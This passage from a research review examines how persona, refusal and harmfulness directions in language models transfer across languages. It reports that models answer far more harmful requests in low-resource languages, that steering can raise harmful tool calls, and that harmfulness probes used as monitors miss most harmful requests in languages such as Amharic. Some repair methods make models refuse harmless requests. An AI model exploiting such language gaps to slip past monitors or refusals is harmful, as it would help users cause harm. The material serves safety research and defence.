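Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default state in low-resource languages is already closer to role-playing. A low score on the English axis does not establish this, because a language offset could lower the default and role-playing scores equally. The distance between the two states is better evidence. They also fitted directions with a second method, which contrasts the assistant with only five characters from the far end of the axis. Multiplying the average length of these directions by their average cosine with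 the English direction gives a distance along the English direction of about 16 units in high-resource languages and 6 in low-resource ones. Even a threshold refitted for each language would have less room between the two states in low-resource languages.

### The Chinese exception

The Chinese axis is the longest of the 31 and has the lowest cosine with the English axis (0.62) of any high-resource language. However, the Chinese default state lies closer to the English assistant end than the default state of any other non-English language. Yoo and colleagues hypothesize that the Chinese persona includes a rule-following component that the English one lacks. They point out that Qwen3 models refuse to answer or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese even though they retain the knowledge, and that training on a narrow task can change a model's wider character.

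Two of their observations are consistent with this. Without steering, Chinese was the only one of nine tested languages in which an instruction to play an amoral character produced no fully harmful answers. "Adherence" also appears in the Jacobian lens output for the assistant end of the Chinese axis. But additional safety training in Chinese would explain the lack of fully harmful answers equally well, and the lens output is noisy, since "adherence" appears next to sexual words from other languages.

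The hypothesis also requires the effects of the training to stay mostly in Chinese. This is possible, since *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* reports that misbehaviour trained into small models in English spreads unevenly to other languages. Comparing these models with ones not trained to avoid these topics would be a better test. If the hypothesis is right, the Chinese axis in the latter should be no more unusual than the French or Japanese one.

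### Steering with the English axis

The differences in direction had only a small effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B in nine languages while it played the same amoral character and responded to harmful requests. Without steering, it gave clear and useful help with these requests 51% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis lowered this to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. Averaged over the strengths tested, steering away along a language's own axis gave a rate 2.1 percentage points higher than steering away along the English axis.

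The gap is small, but the whole effect of pushing away was only about 7 points. In the protective direction, where the effect was much larger, a language's own axis was significantly better at only one strength, by 1.8 points. A developer who wants to make the model safer would apparently lose little by using the English axis.

The angle may have mattered so little because the push was large. Yoo and colleagues scaled the strength to the typical activation length, which was 123–184 units depending on the language, while the English axis is only 23 units long. If a strength of 0.25 means a quarter of the typical length, the push is at least 31 units. Even with a cosine of 0.6 between the English axis and a language's own axis, a push along the English axis would move the activation more than 18 units along the language's own axis. Weaker pushes might reveal larger differences between the axes'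 effects.

### Harmful tool calls

Many models can also act through tools, by writing structured commands that other software carries out. A model may refuse a request in words and issue the harmful command in the same reply, so Bonás and colleagues counted commands instead of refusals. They fitted a direction in each of five languages by weighting activations according to behaviour:

d ∝ average of (z − z̄) h

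Here z is the share of a request's four replies that contained a harmful call, and z̄ is the average share in that language. If z could only be 0 or 1, this would be the difference-of-means direction. The table shows how much the directions raised the rate of harmful calls, in percentage points.

| Model | Mean cosine between languages | Same language | Other languages | Harmful replies used for fitting, per language |
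|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.59 | +59.4 | +63.7 | 4–10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | +24.3 | +13.8 | 77–120 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.90 | +8.0 | +6.0 | 13–27 |

Qwen and Llama have almost the same mean cosine, but changing the language did not weaken the effect in Qwen and removed nearly half of it in Llama. Noise may account for part of this difference. Each Qwen direction is based on at most ten harmful replies out of 140, so the true directions may have a cosine well above the measured 0.59. Llama had many more examples, and its directions also transferred poorly when Bonás and colleagues reversed them to prevent harmful calls, which reduced those calls by 44 points within a language and 20 points across languages.

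Within a model, the similarity between two languages' directions was at best a rough guide to how well they transferred. The Spanish and Portuguese directions were the most similar pair in all three models, and they transferred well to each other in Qwen and Llama. But in Ministral, the largest effect across languages came from using the Hindi direction on Chinese requests.

Transfer between two languages can also be stronger one way than the other. In Qwen, the Spanish direction raised the rate of harmful calls in Portuguese by 87 points, while the Portuguese direction raised it in Spanish by 62. Neither cosine similarity, which is symmetric, nor the starting rates, which were zero, can explain the difference.

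Portuguese output may be easier to steer, or the Spanish direction may contain more of whatever causes the calls. Suppose the direction that causes the calls has a cosine of 0.9 with the Spanish direction and 0.65 with the Portuguese one. The Spanish and Portuguese directions could still have a cosine of 0.92 with each other, yet an equal push along the Spanish one would move the activation 38% further along the causal direction. Comparing the effects of both directions on Chinese and Hindi requests would help to tell these explanations apart.

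It is also unclear what the directions represent. Bonás and colleagues refitted a direction pooled over the five languages, using the label "any call" instead of "harmful call". The new direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the old one in every model. They fitted both on harmful requests, where the two labels largely coincide. The component shared across languages may therefore mainly represent a readiness to use any tool, rather than harmful intent.

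### Persona vectors and personality

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to find a direction for a character trait, such as "evil", from its name and a short description. Kim and Kang (2026) studied how such vectors transfer between languages. According to Yoo and colleagues' summary of the result, "evil" vectors transfer better from high-resource languages to low-resource ones than the other way round. In the figurative-language experiments, however, Bengali worked better as a source of directions than as a target, so resource level alone does not determine which way a direction transfers best.

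Personality can also transfer between languages through a model's weights. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on English dialogues that expressed high or low levels of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and added the difference to Korean and Chinese versions of the same model. The high-extraversion difference raised the Korean model's extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44 on a five-point scale and the Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75.

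The low-extraversion difference lowered these scores only to 3.00 and 2.13, although the English model trained on the same dialogues fell from 2.80 to 1.95. Transfer was therefore much weaker for low extraversion than for high extraversion. A weight change also affects every layer, and its effect can vary with the input, so these results are not evidence that the languages share a single activation direction.

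### Why a persona might vary more than refusal

The contrast with refusal is partly due to the choice of languages. Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions in a sample with only one clearly low-resource language, while Yoo and colleagues included nine. Even for refusal, Ivanova found that directions from Bashkir and Tajik transferred poorly. None of these studies fitted both kinds of direction in the same model and languages.

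A real difference between languages could plausibly arise because the concept is broad. Suppose that playing a character in English moves the activation 4 units along a direction for literary style and 3 units along a perpendicular direction for self-description. In a language that the model writes less well, the activation might move the same 3 units for self-description but none for style. The overall directions, (4, 3) and (0, 3), would have a cosine of 0.6, and the second would be shorter, even though both languages encode style and self-description identically. This would produce the trends that Yoo and colleagues observed. The explanation also fits the literary words at the role-playing end of most axes. Fitting separate directions for style and self-description in each language would test it.

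*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) raises a similar point about English personality directions. Each Big Five trait combines many questionnaire items, so a direction fitted on them represents an average personality. That average could differ between two languages even if every item matched.

Training data may also matter. Lu and colleagues found almost the same main directions of variation between characters in Gemma 2 27B before chat training, which suggests that much of the persona comes from the text the model was first trained on. The persona could therefore differ between languages if text in some of them rarely mentions AI assistants or describes them differently. Developers may also do more chat training in some languages than in others. Yoo and colleagues could not test either explanation because they did not have access to Qwen's training data.

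The extraction method also has a large effect. The table compares average cosines for the two methods that Yoo and colleagues used in Qwen3-32B.

| Comparison | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and another language, Assistant Axis | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| English and another language, second method | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| The two methods within one language | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

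Changing the method rotates the direction about as much as changing the language does. In low-resource languages, the direction from the second method had the same cosine (0.60) with that language's Assistant Axis as with the English one. A low cosine with English may therefore partly reflect an unstable definition of the persona.

The choice of examples can also change which aspect of a trait a direction captures. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares "evil" vectors fitted on descriptions, dialogues and narration. In Apertus-8B, the dialogue vector brought out more sadism and more aggression from wounded pride. If translated instructions lead a model to write dialogue in one language and description in another, the resulting vectors could differ even if the model represents evil the same way in both languages.

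## Weaker alignment in low-resource languages and what it means for safety

In languages with little text online, the Assistant Axis is shorter and less similar to the English one. Models also refuse fewer harmful requests in these languages. Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse, the translated dataset used to argue that the refusal direction is universal, to 23 languages and tested three open chat models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

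| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |

Refusal rates varied widely among the low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), which the averages don't show. Gemma refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili, almost as many as in Japanese (90%). In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals seemed unrelated to harm. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 44% of harmful requests but also 40% of harmless ones. Refusal rates also don't always follow the amount of text online. Llama refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language.

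GPT-4o-mini judged which replies were refusals. People checked 600 of its labels in the low-resource languages and disagreed with 45. In 32 of those 45, GPT-4o-mini had counted an answer as a refusal, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower than the measured ones.

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found some evidence of the same gap in a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test used only 14 prompts per language, and the non-English prompts were worded less directly than the English ones. The test also recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could miss a refusal written in Hausa.

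### Three explanations

A model may answer a harmful request in Khmer for several reasons, and each explanation predicts different results. The model may not represent the request as harmful. It may represent the harm, but with a score too low to trigger a refusal. Or it may represent the harm clearly and still not refuse.

| Explanation | Ranking by harmfulness score within the language | Setting a new threshold | Adding the harmfulness direction to harmful requests |
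|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is not represented | Near chance | Does not help | May cause refusals, but the model's own signal cannot show which requests to steer |
| Harm is represented, but the scores are shifted | Good | Restores detection | Restores refusal |
| Harm is represented, but does not lead to refusal | Good | Does not restore refusal | Has little effect |

Several of these can be true of one model, even in one language. A model might also represent harm in Khmer along a different direction than in English. The English direction would then do poorly at ranking Khmer requests by harmfulness, just as it would if the model didn't represent harm in Khmer at all, but a probe fitted on Khmer would work well.

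### Readable harm with lower scores

Aziz and colleagues argue that the second and third explanations in the table account for more of the gap than the first. They pooled the harmfulness directions of ten high-resource languages into one direction and scored prompts in all 23 languages along it. Within most languages, the AUROC was above 0.85, including some where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores. Adding the pooled direction made the models refuse more often, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition, as expected from their lower scores.

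They then used this signal to repair refusals without retraining the models. The method has four steps:

1. Take the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages and find the ten-dimensional subspace that contains them.
2. Train a logistic regression on activations projected onto this subspace.
3. Choose a threshold, optionally with the help of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language.
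4. If a request scores above the threshold, add the pooled harmfulness direction. Otherwise, ablate it, which reduces needless refusals.

The table compares this method with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer. Results are averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. Both earlier methods had the same 32 examples per class.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
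|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| New method, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New method, with 32 examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST distinguished harmful from harmless requests no better than the unmodified models did, and AdaSteer did much worse. The new method helped, slowed the models by no more than about 2%, and did not lower their scores on a multilingual knowledge test. But even with the extra examples, the models answered a third of the harmful requests. Llama improved only with those examples. With high-resource data alone, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests fell from 26.6 points to 19.0, and adding the examples raised it to 41.5.

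In Gemma, a classifier calibrated on examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well on the other five (mean F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.912 on the same language and 0.908 on the others). So low-resource languages seem to share part of the shift. The classifier transferred much less well in Llama, where the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

The remaining failures help distinguish between the explanations. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful requests that the classifier labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier correctly labelled harmful but the model answered even with the direction added. In Amharic, the classifier caught 84% of harmful requests, yet Qwen still answered 52% of all harmful requests despite the added direction. Llama's failures were divided about equally between the two types.

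Qwen's failures point to a problem between recognising harm and refusing, but some of them may still be due to the shift. The push had the same size in every language, and a larger one might have worked in Amharic.

Most of these results rely on machine-translated prompts, but the method also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and three regional languages. It raised the refusal rate from 6–16% without intervention to 60–89%. Adding the direction to every harmful prompt, whatever the classifier's label, raised the rate only slightly further, to 62–93%, so better detection would have added little.

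### A tenth of the English signal

Oppong and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion in August 2026, from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English harmful–harmless difference remains in each language:

retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the difference-of-means direction in English and r_ℓ is the one in language ℓ. The retained share is 100% if the two are identical, 0% if they are perpendicular, and negative if harmful prompts in language ℓ shift activations the opposite way. The table gives the cosine and the retained share at layer 16 for the translations that native speakers corrected.

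| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 0.08 (3.7%) | 0.12 (5.8%) | 0.14 (8.6%) |
| Hausa | −0.02 (−0.6%) | −0.03 (−1.6%) | 0.03 (1.0%) |
| Amharic | 0.07 (2.1%) | −0.15 (−7.4%) | −0.04 (−1.2%) |
| Swahili | −0.15 (−7.4%) | 0.46 (27.3%) | −0.02 (−1.1%) |

The retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations and negative in six. Swahili in Llama is the only clear case of transfer.

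The retained share equals the cosine between the two directions multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so dividing the share by the cosine gives that ratio. The African-language directions are 28–60% as long as the English ones. If they differed only in length, the retained share would also be 28–60%. Most of the loss therefore comes from a change of direction.

A rotated direction could still represent harm well. Oppong and colleagues tested probes trained in English but report no probes trained in the African languages, so their results can't show whether the models fail to represent harm in those languages or represent it along a different direction. They suggest that the models understand the requests but don't connect them to refusal, citing Mistral's coherent Swahili answer to a harmful Swahili request. In other cases, the models clearly struggled with the language. Native speakers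 found responses that copied the prompt in Twi and responses with corrupted script in Amharic.

The retained share of the English signal also does not match refusal behaviour, measured as the probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase. Hausa retained the least of the English signal overall, but its probability, averaged over the models, was 3.6%, compared with about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. These probabilities may be unreliable, because a model can refuse in other words.

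### How a weak signal can still rank well

A retained share below 10% seems to contradict an AUROC above 0.85, but both can be true. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the class means are Δ apart, then

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Suppose that harmless English requests have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 10, with σ = 0.5. In a second language, the harmful mean falls to 1, so only a tenth of the separation is left. The AUROC is still Φ(1.41), or about 0.92.

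The English threshold of 5 would miss every harmful request in the second language, but a threshold of 0.5 would classify 84% of requests correctly. A few examples are enough to find such a threshold. The success of the repair by Aziz and colleagues therefore shows that enough of the harmfulness signal remains to be usable, but not that the signal is strong.

This depends on the English means being 20 standard deviations apart, which is unusually wide. If they were 4 standard deviations apart, the English AUROC would still be 0.998, but a tenth of that separation in the second language would give an AUROC of only 0.61. Oppong and colleagues don't report the spread of the scores, so we can't tell which case applies to their models.

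A negative value means that harmful requests have a lower mean score than harmless ones, so the bell-curve formula gives an AUROC below 0.5 for any choice of spread. Oppong and colleagues found negative values in Amharic for both Llama and Qwen, whereas Aziz and colleagues could read harm well above chance in the same language and model families. The two studies also disagree about Swahili in Qwen.

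The layer is unlikely to explain the disagreement in Qwen, because the studies used layers 15 and 16. However, they used different harmful prompts, and one study pooled ten languages while the other used English alone. Estimation noise is also an unlikely explanation, because it normally pulls a cosine towards zero, and −0.15 is more than nine times the typical magnitude for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Differences between languages in the topic or form of the harmless prompts could produce negative values. Scoring both sets of prompts along both directions would show which difference matters.

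### Harmless requests that look harmful

In September, Balani and Panda's *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* questioned the high AUROC. A probe could separate PolyRefuse's harmful prompts from its "easy negatives", which are ordinary Alpaca instructions, by detecting violent or criminal vocabulary. Hard negatives are harmless but resemble harmful requests, so they are more difficult to separate this way.

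Balani and Panda used XSTest for this purpose, and the 200 prompts they counted as harmful are correctly labelled, although their description seems to say that these are safe requests written to look unsafe. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for *XSTest*. The safe prompts cover ten types, with 25 prompts each. One type uses words with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?". Others use figures of speech, such as making someone "explode with laughter", or mention violence in a video game. Röttger and colleagues made the unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person" as the thing to kill.

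Logistic-regression probes trained on English activations were tested on machine translations in nine languages. The table shows the AUROC for seven of these languages. It omits French and Vietnamese, for which the AUROC stayed above 0.98 with hard negatives.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: easy | Qwen2.5-7B: hard | Aya-Expanse-8B: easy | Aya-Expanse-8B: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
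| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, hard negatives lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. With hard negatives, the English probe was hardly better than chance in Amharic. Much of its performance there with easy negatives probably came from detecting topic or vocabulary.

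In Qwen, a probe trained only on English separated the easy Amharic prompts almost perfectly, so good transfer does not require pooling ten languages. This makes the choice of prompts a more likely cause of the disagreement about negative cosines.

The size of the drop is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two conditions differ in their harmful prompts and layers as well as their harmless prompts. The harmful prompts come from different datasets. Balani and Panda chose the layer that worked best in English for each condition, which in Qwen was layer 13 of 28 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones. Later layers seem to share less between languages, so some of the drop may come from reading the activations at a later layer. Comparing both conditions at the same layers would test this.

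Translation errors may also contribute to the drops. Balani and Panda measured how closely each back-translation matched the English original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost equal scores, but their drops were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019, so general translation quality does not explain the pattern. But XSTest relies on double meanings, which are especially easy to lose in translation. A literal translation of an idiom about killing time might read as a strange question about killing, and a back-translation check could miss this. Spanish and French share many idioms with English, so their translations would lose fewer of these double meanings.

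It is also unclear whether the amount of training text causes the drop. The resource level still predicted the drop after correcting for translation quality (partial correlation 0.70 in Qwen), but not after also correcting for tokenizer fertility (0.28, p = 0.47). Fertility does not fully explain the drop either, since Qwen's tokenizer splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, yet the drop was 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. Nine languages are too few to separate these factors.

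Balani and Panda conclude that the representation itself gets worse in low-resource languages, but they trained no probes on Amharic, Swahili or Telugu, so their results show only that the English probe stops working. Comparing a probe trained on each language with the English one, using matched prompts written by native speakers, would settle this. If both probes fail in Amharic, the model does not represent the distinction linearly at that layer. If only the English probe fails, the model uses a different direction for Amharic.

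Better support for a language seems to help. In Sarvam-30B, the model built for Indian languages, the harmfulness directions stayed close to the English one even when the harmless prompts closely matched the harmful ones.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova's results from October make it less plausible that languages divide simply into those where transfer works and those where it fails. Ivanova added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B while it responded to harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests the model answered.

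| Language | Without steering | With the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The English direction prevented nearly all harmful answers in Belarusian and just over half in the other two languages, possibly because Belarusian is close to Russian, which has far more training text. But relatedness alone is not enough, as Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian in the tests by Aziz and colleagues. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and the methods of counting refusals differ.

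At the layer used for steering, the Bashkir refusal direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, but adding the English direction still caused many refusals in Bashkir. The later layers can evidently turn a shift along the English direction into a refusal even when harmful Bashkir requests don't normally cause that shift. So a near-zero cosine, like most of those Oppong and colleagues measured, does not mean that steering with the English direction will fail.

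But the same steering might also make the model refuse harmless Bashkir requests, which Ivanova didn't test, so its success isn't evidence that the model recognises harm either. The similarity between the Bashkir and English directions peaked at layers 35–40, later than the layer 30 used for steering, while the Tajik peak came earlier, at layers 20–25. Comparing languages at one fixed layer can therefore make them look less alike than they are. The low cosine similarity may also be partly noise, because there were few refused requests to fit the direction on, as in Yoruba.

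All of these experiments used one model. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages, relied on a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

### What a safety monitor would miss

A developer could use a harmfulness probe to flag requests for blocking or review. Harmless requests are usually far more common than harmful ones, so the threshold has to be strict enough to keep false alarms rare. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful requests at that strict threshold.

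We can estimate the effect from Qwen's AUROCs for hard negatives. We again assume that the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, and that the developer sets a separate threshold for each language so that it flags 1% of harmless requests.

| Language | AUROC | Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.997 | 3.9 | 94% |
| French | 0.993 | 3.5 | 87% |
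| Hindi | 0.931 | 2.1 | 41% |
| Swahili | 0.786 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 0.2 | 2% |

Even in Hindi, the monitor would miss more than half of the harmful requests despite an AUROC of 0.931. These estimates may be optimistic. Balani and Panda cite a 2026 study by Llorente-Saguer in which ShieldGemma-9B, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. The same calculation would predict about 44%.

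Users' harmless requests are a mixture of easy and hard negatives. Most look nothing like a harmful request, so a monitor would do better on ordinary traffic than it does in the table. It would do worse for people whose legitimate work involves sensitive subjects, such as nurses asking about overdoses or teachers asking about wars. A threshold low enough to avoid missing real harm would flag many of their requests.

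XSTest may also be easier than other matched sets. According to Balani and Panda, Schwarz (2026) matched harmful and harmless prompts by topic and form and found that the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe fell from above 0.99 to 0.59–0.69. Some of the weakness that appears in Swahili may therefore already exist in English, where XSTest does not reveal it, although Schwarz did not compare languages.

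Using a threshold set in English for every language adds calibration error to these losses. A few labelled examples in each language can correct the threshold, but no threshold can fix a probe that no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. A sensible test of a monitor would therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and report for each language the share of harmful requests caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

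### Repairs by steering

The AdaSteer results show that a repair can raise refusals of harmful requests by making the model refuse almost everything. A simpler method that uses no examples from the target language has the same problem. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) applied activation capping to a refusal direction from English prompts instead of the Assistant Axis, so that every activation had at least a fixed minimum score. The method has no separate step for deciding whether a request is harmful. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B at the highest minimum tested.

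| Language | Harmful refused before | Change in percentage points | Harmless refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | +49 | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | +38 | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | +35 | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | +51 | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | +11 | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | −10 | 0% |

Results improved in Igala with few refusals of harmless requests, but in Hausa the model refused half of the harmless requests. The method made Llama-3-8B refuse all or nearly all harmless requests in every language. A version using a single sparse-autoencoder feature changed the model's output less, but Faruna did not count how many harmless requests it refused.

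These refusal counts should be read with caution. A manual check found that the 7–8 billion parameter models often replied that they were unsure of the language, which the study counted as a refusal, so the gains in these models are upper limits. The study also found starting refusal rates of 1% in Yoruba and 11% in Arabic, while Aziz and colleagues measured 44% and 83% in the same Qwen model. The prompts were different, but a gap this large suggests that one of the methods miscounts refusals. This makes the apparent harm in Arabic hard to interpret, especially as Wang and colleagues found that adding the English direction worked in nearly all of their languages, including Arabic.

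Choosing the size of the push is also difficult. In the sentiment experiments by Laurent and colleagues, a push that suited a high-resource language could be too large for a low-resource one. But harmful requests in low-resource languages start with lower scores, so they need a larger push to reach the refusal range. The strength that restores refusals may therefore be close to the strength that damages the text, and it has to be tuned for each language.

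Training can address problems that steering can't. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety-training term that rewards a model for representing the same content along the same line in different languages. This targets the rotation that Oppong and colleagues measured, which a new threshold doesn't change. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it could still fail in a language the model barely understands, because there may be little meaning to align.

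The right fix depends on how the model fails. A new threshold would help most with Gemma's remaining errors, since most are requests that the classifier misclassified. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier already recognised most of PolyRefuse's harmful requests, but the English probe could barely separate XSTest's harmful requests from harmless lookalikes. Pushing Qwen harder towards refusal would therefore probably also block many of those lookalikes. Unless a probe fitted on Amharic separates the two much better, Qwen first needs to learn more Amharic.

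## Differences of culture and differences of language

An Amharic concept direction can have a low cosine similarity to the English one for two reasons. The model may encode the same content differently in Amharic, or the Amharic examples may have different content because speakers mean something else by a word or judge an act differently. A difference in encoding makes probes and filters fail even though the content is the same, but the model should represent a difference in content.

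### Four hard examples

Some emotion words have no exact equivalent in other languages. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work noting that Tahitian has no direct word for "sadness" and Amharic no exact term for "surprise". A translator has to choose the nearest word, which might also cover other states, such as tiredness. A direction fitted on that word would differ from the English sadness direction even if the model represented sadness identically in both languages. Fitting both directions on descriptions of the same situations, without emotion words, would avoid this.

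A polite refusal can make a difference in expression look like a difference in meaning. Suppose speakers of one language usually decline an invitation by saying they will think about it. A literal English translation sounds undecided, so a researcher who labels the English text will mislabel the reply as undecided. If the label records what the speaker intends, the polite reply gets the same label as a blunt "no".

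Some activities are legal in one country but not in another. For example, adults can legally buy cannabis in Canada but not in France, and people speak French in both. If a user asks in French for a shop that sells cannabis, whether they are asking for help with a crime depends on where they are, which can't be determined from the language.

Some facts also vary by country, as with the local questions in TruthfulQA. For example, "The emergency number is 911" is true in Mexico and false in Spain, although people speak Spanish in both.

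### Crossing language with country

Most multilingual datasets pair each language with one country, so they can't separate the two causes. Suppose that the concept direction for language ℓ and country k is

v(ℓ, k) = g + e(ℓ) + d(k)

where g is the shared component, e(ℓ) is what the encoding of the language adds and d(k) is what the country's culture adds. If every Korean example is about South Korea, only the sum of e and d is measurable. Asking about several countries in each language separates them:

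v(ℓ₁, k) − v(ℓ₂, k) = e(ℓ₁) − e(ℓ₂)

v(ℓ, k₁) − v(ℓ, k₂) = d(k₁) − d(k₂)

The first line compares two languages on one country, and the second compares two countries in one language. The model is simplified because it leaves out any interaction between language and country. There would be an interaction if, for example, a language model's information about Korean weddings came only from Korean text, which might be the case.

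In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using 50 questions from BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in different countries. They turned the questions into sentences to complete, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". They crossed seven countries (South Korea, North Korea, the US, the UK, Spain, Mexico and China) with the language variety of each, counting British and American English separately. They then used a transcoder to trace which features influenced which others, and computed a weighted overlap ratio between the resulting maps.

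The overlap averaged 0.25 when the country changed and the language stayed the same, but only 0.01–0.03 when the language changed, for example from Korean to English, and the country stayed the same. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model organises cultural knowledge mainly by language.

The comparison is uneven, however, because two sentences in one language share every word except the country's name, while translations share almost none. The measure is also strict, because a connection matches only if the features at both ends match. If half of the features matched, independently of one another, only a quarter of the connections would match.

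The results in American English suggest that even the differences between countries come largely from wording.

| Names of the two countries | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Both one word (Spain, Mexico, China) | 0.43–0.54 |
| Both two words (South Korea, North Korea, the US, the UK) | 0.30–0.56 |
| One of each | 0.15–0.19 |

Questions about China overlapped more with those about Mexico (0.44) than with those about South Korea (0.17). Culture can hardly explain this, but the extra word in "South Korea" could, because it shifts every later token. Name length might also explain a result that Cho and colleagues found puzzling. In South Korean, questions about the two Koreas overlapped by only 0.10, while those about North Korea overlapped by 0.35–0.38 with those about the US, the UK and China, whose usual Korean names, like North Korea's, have two syllables.

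Paraphrases in one language are a better baseline because they change the wording but not the language. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) used this baseline to test 18 open models on questions about mythology. The correctness of a model's answers was roughly twice as decoupled between languages as between paraphrases. Changing the language therefore has a larger effect than rewording on which cultural knowledge a model can use.

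Researchers can also apply crossed designs to the text that models write. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). With the country stated in every prompt, switching from English to the local language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice 0.14 points towards individualism. GPT-5.4's scores did not change significantly.

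If a language came with its speakers' values, these shifts should have been in the same direction. But the shifts are small, and neither is statistically significant after a strict correction for testing three models (p = 0.017 and 0.034).

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested each of 11 models on 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote about it neutrally. A probe then placed the neutral passages on the line between the two sides. Differences between prompt wordings for the same model, language and topic accounted for 88% of the variation in placement. Of the rest, language and its interactions accounted for 62%, compared with 12% for everything to do with the choice of model.

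This large effect of language may not be cultural. The language that leaned furthest to one side changed from topic to topic, and the pattern matched the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, no better than chance. With only 16 languages, though, this test could miss a moderate match. All the models also received the same translated phrases, so one slanted Greek phrase would have shifted them all in the same way.

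Cultural content in the output can be equally hard to interpret. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models draw on different cultural context when asked the same question in different languages. According to *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), such context can consist largely of names and wording. Translating the wording and masking the names made a story's source language much harder to recognise.

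### Culture neurons and the limits of subtraction

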